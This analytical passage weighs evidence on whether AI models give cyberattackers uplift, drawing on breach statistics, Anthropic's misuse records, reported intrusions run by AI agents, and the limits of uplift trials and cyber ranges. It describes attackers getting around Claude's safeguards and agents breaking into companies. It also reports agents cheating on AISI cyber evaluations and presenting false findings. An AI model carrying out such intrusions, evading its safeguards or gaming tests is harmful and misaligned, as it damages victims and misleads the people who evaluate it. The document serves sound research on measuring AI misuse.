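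Verizon also compared the AI data with its records of real breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access, but it started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful. This evidence is limited because phishing's share could stay the same if all kinds of breaches increased together. In addition, the breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so they overlap with only the first eight months of Anthropic's records.

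Attacks on software vulnerabilities, the category that includes SQL injection, increased and became the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) connects this with AI that shortens attacks "from months to hours". AI may have contributed, but organisations had also become slower to fix their systems, which alone could have led to more break-ins. They fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

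### Requests without a comparison group

Anthropic's records show how often attackers ask for each kind of help, and the most common request isn't necessarily the one for which AI makes the most difference. In an invented example, 100 attackers ask for help with malware and 5 ask for help with lateral movement, and all of them succeed. Without AI, 90 of the first group would have succeeded using existing tools, but only 1 of the second. AI therefore raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for malware and 80 for lateral movement.

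The 54 accounts could just as easily have belonged to experienced intruders who used Claude to save a few minutes of typing. For some of the work, they could also have bought access to company networks from criminals instead of using AI. Verizon found that access typically cost about $700 with an ordinary account and about $1,300 with an administrator's account. A buyer with an administrator's account can skip the search for higher privileges, which often accompanies lateral movement.

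Guru and colleagues also don't report how often Claude refused, how often its help worked or how many of the 832 accounts attacked anyone. Anthropic can't see what its users do with other companies' models or with open models on their own computers. Attackers who want to hide a live intrusion have good reason to choose an open model, so 6.5% could be well below the share of attackers who use AI for lateral movement.

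Anthropic could learn more from its own safeguards. It now blocks some prohibited activity as it happens on its most capable models, and sends riskier requests that could also be legitimate through a programme for verified defenders. If it introduced a new block for a random half of suspicious accounts first, it could compare how far each half got with its attacks, using the unblocked half as a control group. However, this would mean knowingly leaving some attackers unblocked for a while, and blocked users could continue with another model.

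## Reports of intrusions in which attackers used AI

Anthropic's account records show what attackers asked for, but little about what happened to the companies they attacked. Investigators have since described individual intrusions in much more detail, in some cases after recovering the attackers' instructions to the AI. Their reports are good evidence that AI agents now carry out real attacks, sometimes for people who seem to know little about hacking. The reports are weaker evidence of uplift, because they also lack a comparison with what the attackers could have done without AI.

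### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the clearest account of an agent moving through real victims' networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a group working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

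The attackers were skilled. They had built software that split an attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. They also got past Claude's safeguards. A person chose each target, and the copies of Claude Code then mapped its systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. They carried out the break-in once a person approved it.

Inside a network, the agents collected credentials, tested which systems each one opened, and used the credentials to reach more systems. Guru and colleagues later described one such route, in which the agent used a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's cloud systems, found keys and access tokens there, and used them to move through those systems. It also adapted when it encountered unexpected software. The credential testing is stronger evidence that language models help attackers than a well-executed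 exploit would be, because working out which credential opens which system is the part of lateral movement that public resources help with least.

The web server flaw was server-side request forgery, not SQL injection. This kind of flaw lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. Anthropic lists database exploitation tools among the group's software, and these may have included programs for SQL injection. But in Anthropic's only detailed example of database theft, the agent logged in with stolen credentials.

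Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure how the work was divided, not how much AI improved the attackers' results. A spy agency that needed ten operators for a campaign without AI and two with it would save 80% of the labour, but if it attacked the same targets with the same success, it would steal no more than before. Its results would improve only if the other eight operators attacked other targets.

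The agents were also unreliable. Claude's output sometimes included credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Trained spies can do that more easily than novices. Anthropic based its account on its own customers' activity, which gave it a detailed view. But it didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check how far the intruders got.

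### Attackers with little apparent skill

A case from June 2026 is more relevant to novices. An attacker broke into a server and used it as a base for further attacks. The server's owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning up and shared them with OALABS, a malware research group. According to the group's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the files included more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

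Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who mostly used Claude and gave it vague orders such as "recon this". Claude researched the target's exposed services, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and collected data. The article doesn't mention SQL injection or movement between machines inside the 14 breached companies. The models were at least one generation old. They blocked only ten requests across all the sessions, mostly when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, and he got around most of the blocks. The logs contain no sign that he made any money.

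OALABS inferred that the attacker lacked skill from his prompts and his mistakes, such as asking Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name. Neither is conclusive. An expert might also type "recon this" if the agent needed no more than that, and someone who is careless about their identity can still know how to attack a server. The attacker also seems to have repeatedly stolen other people's installed copies of Claude, which takes some ability unless an agent does it.

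Even so, the agent probably gave the attacker a large uplift, because the logs show it doing technical work that he showed no sign of being able to do himself. RAND's repeat with coding agents did not settle whether a novice could get an agent to work. Here, a person with little apparent skill got one to work against real companies, although nobody knows how many similar people tried and failed.

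In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four more groups, which had carried out attacks between May and August. Two had built sophisticated software to direct their models. The other two had less technical expertise but still compromised several targets, NDTV reported. All four had left their AI systems open on the web, so CrowdStrike could examine what the groups did and which models they used. They almost always used older versions of Claude and of DeepSeek, a family of open Chinese models, and all four evaded safeguards.

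Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, said the groups used no new techniques or previously unknown flaws. They relied on common weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. Concluding that AI brought the less skilled groups up to the level of the others would require knowing how many targets each group tried and how hard they were to breach. The more capable groups may have chosen better-defended companies.

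### Attacks on hundreds of companies

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched attackers' agents at work. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), he describes finding more than 20 exposed control panels that attackers were probably using to run Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents. He also found panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers.

The most active attacker wrote in Chinese and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Their instructions, fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, listed preferred ways of breaking in. The agents therefore needed little direction, but this doesn't show how much the attacker knew. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100, according to *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters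 story published by NDTV.

In one attack, the agents found no way into a large company's main application, so they searched for its other systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the panel's server. Fagerland considered this well beyond a script kiddie's ability. Reuters doesn't identify the flaw as SQL injection, and the search wasn't lateral movement, because the agents were still outside the company's network when they switched targets.

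Reuters also independently checked part of the story by contacting victims it identified from the Cairn records. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attack had hit a separate product support site. Two smaller businesses confirmed they had been compromised. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website.

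Only four of the more than 100 reported break-ins were confirmed, though most companies have little reason to discuss a breach with a journalist. The evidence for the rest is the panels' records, which may include false claims by the agents. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) that the news outlet The Next Web couldn't confirm all the intrusions either.

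Google's security researchers reported a more extensively automated attack tool in November 2026. It compares a web application's code before and after a security fix, works out what the flaw was, writes an exploit and uses it without asking a person for approval. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the tool's operator seemed to be targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, called it the first case her team had identified in which an attacker automated all of these steps to get into organisations. The magazine gives no number of successful break-ins. Such a tool could exploit a recently fixed SQL injection flaw, but Google's findings, as the magazine describes them, cover web applications in general.

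Google also described a campaign against customers of PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers. The attacker used language models to test known flaws and choose targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations. Two security companies, GreyNoise and Blackpoint, observed the campaign separately. SC Media reports that the attacker took under four hours to go from an empty workspace to a real break-in. PaperCut had released emergency fixes a few days earlier because attackers were exploiting the flaws, so AI wasn't needed to discover them.

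The PaperCut agents ran a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software. Fagerland thinks the attacker who targeted the online shops ran DeepSeek inside Claude Code. If so, safeguards built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have made little difference, because the attackers were using another company's model.

### Signs of faster lateral movement

The PaperCut campaign may also have included work inside victims' networks. The CyberSec Guru's *The AI swarm that breached 440 PaperCut servers worldwide* (2026) reports that, according to GreyNoise, agents gained administrator control of a victim's whole Windows network about two hours after breaking in. The agents reportedly had free tools for stealing and using Windows credentials, and the model chose among them based on what it found. This would be strong evidence that the model helped with lateral movement, but the account is second-hand.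 Gaining administrator control also doesn't show which machines the agents actually entered.

CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report gives broader figures on "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average for criminals fell to 29 minutes, a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. CrowdStrike links this change to AI.

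The average can't show how much of the change came from AI, because it includes criminals who didn't use it. It could also have fallen because more intruders started with a stolen administrator's password. Defenders may also have gotten better at stopping slow intruders before they reached a second machine, and intruders stopped that early have no breakout time to include in the average. CrowdStrike could narrow down the causes by reporting intrusions with signs of AI separately and comparing them with others that began in the same way.

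### The argument that AI makes attacks worse

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, thinks these dangers are exaggerated. Infosecurity Magazine reported that at a conference in Dublin in November 2026, she called the idea that AI will automatically make attackers better "marketing nonsense". She sees AI as a productivity tool that is only as good as the person using it, and thinks it often makes attacks less effective.

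Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't work, or that doesn't do what the comments in its code describe. Larson also described a phishing group that used to impersonate US government bodies convincingly. Since the group adopted AI, its emails often haven't matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have been blank. In another case, attackers used language models to write an exploit for three browser flaws. The exploit often malfunctioned and caused so much suspicious activity that defenders could easily spot it.

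Other investigators have found similar failures. Google reported that many AI-written exploits didn't work. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who had an agent search for targets and start attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. Axios reported that in one ransomware case, the AI encrypted the victim's data in a way that made recovery impossible and may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. If it did invent the address, the attacker couldn't have received the money.

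Larson could compare the phishing group before and after it adopted AI, which is rare outside experiments. But she described the quality of the group's emails, not how many people fell for them. If the group can now write ten poor emails in the time it used to spend on one good one, it may still have more victims than before.

Investigators may also recognise AI-written code partly by its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, attackers use AI to write 100 programs, 40 of them bad and 60 good. Analysts recognise 30 of the bad programs as AI-written but only 6 of the good ones, and assume that people wrote the rest. They would then conclude that 83% of the AI-written programs (30 of 36) are bad, when the true figure is 40%.

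Larson's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI improves every attack. It is less relevant to SQL injection and lateral movement, because most of it concerns phishing and malware. She also accepts that AI makes it faster and easier to exploit flaws long known to security specialists. Her disagreement with CrowdStrike and Google is therefore mostly about how much it matters when attackers carry out familiar attacks faster.

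### Whether speed and scale count as uplift

An old technique can still produce uplift if attackers can use it against more targets. Vanderlee expects that this greater reach will probably make up for any fall in attackers' success rates. The invented figures below show how that could happen, and why the comparison should include free tools.

| | By hand | With a free scanner | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
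| Attempts per month | 20 | 300 | 400 |
| Success rate | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Break-ins per month | 3 | 12 | 20 |

Each attempt with AI is only a third as likely to succeed as one by hand, as Larson might expect, yet the attacker breaks into almost seven times as many companies, a gain of 17 break-ins a month. A free scanner would already have provided over half of that gain, so the uplift over existing public resources is 8 break-ins a month.

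A scanner or an ordinary script could have done more of the attack if the targets all ran the same flawed product, because an attacker can write one exploit and use it on all of them. Cl0p's SQL injection campaign did comparable damage before agents like these existed. The hundreds of PaperCut targets are therefore weak evidence that AI made a new scale of attack possible.

The number of victims is also a poor measure of how much the AI contributed. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an attacker who achieved more than 900 successful exploits with help from Claude Code. That is several times the number of break-ins at the online shops, where agents did nearly all the work.

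The attack on the online shops is better evidence that AI helps attackers by increasing the scale of their attacks, because the agents had to look for different ways into different sites. Successful intrusions took about 23 hours each. At that pace, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to break into 100 sites, but the agents did it in about three weeks. An expert might work faster than the agents, and a scanner might have found some of the flaws in minutes. Running a free scanner on the same sites, with their owners' permission, would show how many of the break-ins depended on AI.

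Fagerland estimated that running the models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. By comparison, Verizon found that criminals typically charge about $700 for access to a company through an ordinary account. The two figures aren't equivalent, because access to a shop's website may be worth much less than a login to a company's internal network, and the $50 covers only the use of the models. Still, a cost this low could make it worthwhile to attack businesses too small to interest a skilled criminal.

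Attackers' speed matters most against companies that install fixes quickly. Suppose attackers used to take a week to write an exploit after a fix came out and now take four hours. A company that takes 43 days to install the fix, the median in Verizon's data, is exposed for almost 43 days instead of 36. A company that takes five days used to be safe from these attackers and is now exposed for nearly all of those five days.

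### Failures and attackers nobody sees

Investigators usually hear about an attack because it succeeded or because the attacker was careless, so they can't tell from 20 break-ins by novices with agents whether 40 novices tried or 40,000. NorForge's records are unusually useful because they include failures. Lowyat.NET's *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports an average success rate of about 10% across three groups of attackers. But people who couldn't get an agent running would leave no control panel to find, so the failure rate among everyone who tries is probably higher.

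It is also unclear what the successful attackers would have done without AI. The man in OALABS's case might have given up, but he might also have run a free scanner or bought stolen passwords. Researchers could use his logs to help answer this by checking, for each of the 14 breaches, whether a working exploit was already public and whether Claude had to change it.

The best-documented attackers may be unusually careless, because investigators learned about many of them from exposed servers and control panels. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, also collected prompt logs that attackers had left behind. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs came from hackers of all skill levels, so carelessness isn't limited to novices. But careful attackers are probably underrepresented, and they may include many of the people who use AI to move quietly through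 networks.

Commercial interests also influence which cases become public. CrowdStrike, Google and NorForge all sell security products or services, and a series of intrusions by AI agents attracts more attention than one that used a stolen password. A company that investigates 50 intrusions and finds that attackers used AI in two has a reason to write about those two. Larson's employer also sells security products, and may benefit from her view that companies can keep defending themselves in the same way. Anthropic has mixed incentives, since its espionage report showed that its safeguards had failed but also advertised Claude's capabilities and recommended using AI for defence.

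The reports may still be accurate, and Reuters' check of NorForge's findings adds credibility because Reuters doesn't sell security. But even accurate reports can mislead if companies publish only the most striking ones. A security company could largely avoid this by reporting on every intrusion it investigated in a given year, including how the attacker got in, whether they moved to other machines and whether there were signs of AI use.

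## Why test results may not carry over to real attacks

Trials and simulated networks allow comparisons that reports of real intrusions don't, because those reports have no control group. But the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the tasks aren't realistic, nobody should care about the uplift. Some differences between tests and real attacks make uplift look too large and others too small, and researchers have measured only a few of them.

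### Networks where nobody fights back

Most tests don't penalize an attacker for being noticed. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the institute's cyber ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. On a monitored network, those alerts could lead defenders to stop the attack. Tests without defenders therefore tend to overstate uplift.

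Booz Allen, an American consultancy and defence contractor, put decoys such as fake passwords, services and files in a test network and let agents based on several models attack it. Sant-Miller's *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* reports that the best arrangement, which connected the decoys to automatic responses, cut the agents' success by more than 95% compared with a network without decoys.

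Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this result. Sant-Miller's article promotes Guile, a product that plants such decoys. Booz Allen (2026) launched Guile and its report on AI attackers in the same press release. Sant-Miller doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate without decoys, so the fall could have been from 80% to under 4% or from 20% to under 1%.

The agents also had only two hours. Decoys work partly by wasting an attacker's time, so an agent that needed three hours to get past false leads and reach a real server would count as a failure, even though a criminal could keep going. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. Decoys should still help against a patient attacker, because defenders in a live test could start containing an agent within seconds of its touching a trap, but the reduction could be much smaller than 95%.

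Decoys can also lower an agent's success rate without lowering the relative advantage it gives attackers, because decoys fool people too. Suppose 40% of novices with an agent reach their target in an undefended network, and 10% do without one. If decoys cut both rates by 95%, to 2% and 0.5%, uplift falls from 30 percentage points to 1.5, but novices with an agent are still four times as likely to succeed. If the decoys fooled only agents, 2% of novices would succeed with an agent and 10% without one. Booz Allen tested no human attackers, so its result is consistent with either case.

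Tests without defenders can also hide the benefit of speed. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* describes research for another of the company's products, in which a security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a commander's approval, while an autonomous attacker took over the whole network in six minutes. In a test without defenders, a six-minute attack scores the same as a six-hour one. Such tests may therefore understate how much a model helps attackers against a company that monitors its network but responds slowly.

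Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models on a network that it describes as defended. Eight reached at least lateral movement, and four of those took full control of the network. Only Claude Mythos did so from outside without credentials. Booz Allen used security logs and intrusion sensors to check what each model had done. This is a good way to catch false claims, but it hinders an attacker much less than staff trying to remove the intruder would.

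### Limits on computing budget

Researchers usually stop an agent once it has used a set number of tokens, which can make a capable model look weak. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks could be solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million.

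A low token limit probably hides more of a model's ability at lateral movement than at SQL injection. AISI found that the computing an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. A textbook SQL injection takes only a few steps, while no model finished AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

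Many criminals could afford the larger token budgets. An attempt at a cyber range using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so tests with low token limits understate how much models would help a ransomware gang. Those tests may be more realistic for a teenager with little money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting success rates at several budgets. It also warns that when extra computing doesn't seem to help, the cause may be the test's rules rather than the model.

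The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million.

Testing a model without good supporting software can also understate how much it could help an attacker, who might build or download such software. Booz Allen gave its 18 models a computer and let them issue one command at a time. When it added software that managed tools and memory, a Claude Sonnet model performed almost as well as the much stronger Mythos. Incalmo had similarly improved weaker models' results in the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic study.

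### Targets a model may already know

If a model was trained on the solution to a public challenge, its score on that challenge overstates how well it would do against an unfamiliar target. This effect is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their training data.

Tests by Booz Allen give a rough indication that success on planted flaws may not carry over to real ones. Models of all kinds scored near the maximum at finding a flaw the company had planted in a small program, but nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Booz Allen reports that only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the real flaw, so those models presumably weren't among the nine.

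The gap is large, but familiarity explains at most part of it. The second program was much larger and its flaw more subtle, so it would have been harder even for a model that had never seen either kind of problem. A fairer test would compare planted and natural flaws in programs of similar size.

In a trial with people, a model's training on public solutions may not distort uplift (the gain in success rate from using the model) much, because the control group can look up the same solutions. Suppose novices with web search solve 60% of published challenges and 20% of new ones, while novices with a model solve 90% and 50%. Both groups score 40 points higher on published challenges, so uplift is 30 points on both kinds. If the organisers forbid participants to look up solutions, the control group loses that help but the model's users still get it through the model, so the trial overstates uplift.

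Prior knowledge is also a real advantage when attackers use published flaws, as many do, though it is less useful for lateral movement.

Agents sometimes get points without doing the intended task. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent finds the flag through a mistake in the test setup, it hasn't shown that it can carry out the SQL injection the challenge was meant to test. Unless researchers read the records and discount such attempts, the score will be too high.

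### Refusals and safeguards

Some researchers switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as AISI did for Zero Energy. This overstates how much the model would help an attacker who has access only to the protected version. Leaving the safeguards on can understate the help a real attacker would get, because a volunteer whose request is refused has less reason than a criminal to keep trying or switch to another model. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the AI users had requests refused.

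A refusal rate from one test may not apply elsewhere. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused an attack task that required stealth, while a version adapted for cybersecurity work carried it out. Open models may refuse little. Safeguards barely affected AISI's tests of them, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a newer open model that helped with offensive tasks without objection. The uplift that a closed model's safeguards prevent therefore depends partly on how good the open alternatives are.

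### How volunteers differ from criminals

Researchers can't recruit the attackers they most want to study. According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers instead rely on students, professionals and specialists, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of real attackers.

A criminal who expects to make money may work harder than a volunteer. In the 2025 biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 69% of participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap was 17 points among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, which hints that AI helps committed people more. Attendance was almost the same in both groups, so there is little sign that AI changed who stayed. But the difference between the two gaps is less than 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

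Giving attackers more time can raise or lower uplift. On a fairly easy attack, 30% of novices might finish in a day with AI, compared with 10% without it. After a month of reading tutorials, the rates might be 60% and 55%, so a one-day trial would overstate the benefit to a patient criminal. On a hard attack, both rates might be zero after a day, and AI's benefit would appear only later. RAND's eight-hour limit could therefore have made uplift look too large on its easiest attack chain and too small on the harder ones.

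Volunteers in these trials have permission to attack and don't risk prison. Criminals may avoid the best closed models because the company can see their requests, or reject an agent's suggestion because it would attract attention. Either choice would make models less useful to them than to volunteers, but trials with no penalty for getting caught can't measure how much less. Researchers could imitate some of the risk by paying participants for success and deducting part of the payment each time they set off an alarm.

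### The moving baseline

Uplift also changes when the alternatives improve, even if the tested model stays the same. AI-written answers in search engines already give control groups some help, and free models now provide much more of the help that used to require a commercial service. In the invented example below, 60% of novices complete an attack with a new closed model.

| What the novices could use instead | Completion rate without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
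|---|---|---|
| Search without AI answers | 20% | 40 points |
| Search with AI answers | 28% | 32 points |
| Best free model on the new model's release day | 45% | 15 points |
| Best free model six months later | 58% | 2 points |

All four uplift figures are correct. The first measures how much language models have helped attackers overall. The last shows that withdrawing the new model after six months would achieve little, because attackers would have an alternative nearly as good.

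A six-month lag for open-weight models is realistic. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from China, did about as well on short tasks, including attacks on websites, as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

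These results suggest a free model could replace a closed one sooner for SQL injection than for lateral movement. But AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls in a range lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

The gap may not stay this narrow. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder.

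Open models can be cheaper to run than closed ones. AISI estimated that a range attempt using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the two Claude models. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the range, so an attacker would have to weigh its low price against its lower chance of success.

### How quickly results age

The models in a trial may be out of date before the results appear. AISI found that, with a 2.5-million-token limit, the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, the best models available when RAND published its trial could complete tasks almost four times as long as the newest models in the trial could.

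Models that can complete longer tasks don't necessarily give attackers greater uplift, and researchers can't easily repeat a trial to check whether uplift has grown. They can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but Paskov and colleagues note that a trial needs a new group of participants. Those participants will also have had more practice with AI than the previous group, so a rise in uplift could come from more experienced users as well as better models.

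The biology trial shows how much an old result can depend on mistakes that newer models don't make. Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement in completing their main sequence of tasks. Some people attributed this to the importance of practical skill that no text can teach, while others blamed the models. In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went back to the records to find out which explanation was better.

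In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them in the laboratory. Of the 77 people with AI, 56 had apparently chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so the laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

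The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. In the original trial, the AI group was ahead at every step except finishing this task, and over the weeks AI users became less convinced that the models were helping. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

By a rough calculation, better advice could have raised the AI group's success rate on this task from 16% to 32%. Sixty people in the group got as far as ordering materials. If all of them had made the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at laboratory work. Practical skill also seems to matter, since 17 of the 29 who made the right choices still failed.

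Nobody gave the newer models to a new group of novices, so the reanalysis can't show how much those models would help them. But the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat a weak result from 2025 as evidence about the models of late 2026.

Wrong advice may also explain some of the failures in RAND's hacking trial, which used models from the same period. RAND could check by finding where participants got stuck in the chat logs and asking a current model the same questions. This would be much cheaper than a new trial, but a better answer would often have changed what the participant asked next.

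### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of their own research platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

The best models combined several flaws to move laterally and reach data they weren't allowed to see. One model found a five-step route to other users' work for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers fixed the problem and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens.

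The exercise is also some evidence that success in simulated networks carries over to real systems, because nobody had planted the flaws. But the agents started inside the system, and AISI doesn't describe anyone trying to remove them. AISI's basic alerting system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An agent that succeeds in an unmonitored range might therefore be caught on a well-monitored platform.

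The cost of tokens understates what defenders spend because it leaves out engineers' time. When the models reviewed source code, they produced many alarming reports about problems that were minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. An attacker has less sorting to do because one working route is enough.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the freedom to choose whom to attack and when as one advantage attackers have. It also lists advantages for defenders, who design their own networks and can watch what happens in them. Which side benefits more from AI therefore depends on how each uses it, and a test of how much AI helps attackers measures only one side.

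Suppose half of all companies have a flaw that an attacker could use, and attackers choose targets at random. The invented figures below show that the same uplift can accompany either more or fewer break-ins.

| | Companies with a usable flaw | Success against those companies | Break-ins per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Only attackers use AI | 50% | 40% | 20 |
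| Attackers and defenders use AI | 20% | 40% | 8 |

AI doubles attackers' success rate against vulnerable companies in both of the last two rows. Break-ins double in one row, but fall by a fifth in the other because defenders have fixed many of the flaws. Trials of attackers would show the same uplift in both cases.

The improvement could disappear if AI also helps attackers find the companies that haven't fixed their flaws. A hundred attacks aimed only at those companies would produce 40 break-ins, however many others had protected themselves. The protected companies would be safer, but the vulnerable ones might be attacked more often than before.

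Because open models lag behind the best closed ones, defenders who can use the closed models first have perhaps 4 to 7 months to look for flaws before attackers can get similar help without safeguards. But finding a flaw helps only once someone fixes it, and Verizon's data showed that organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting.
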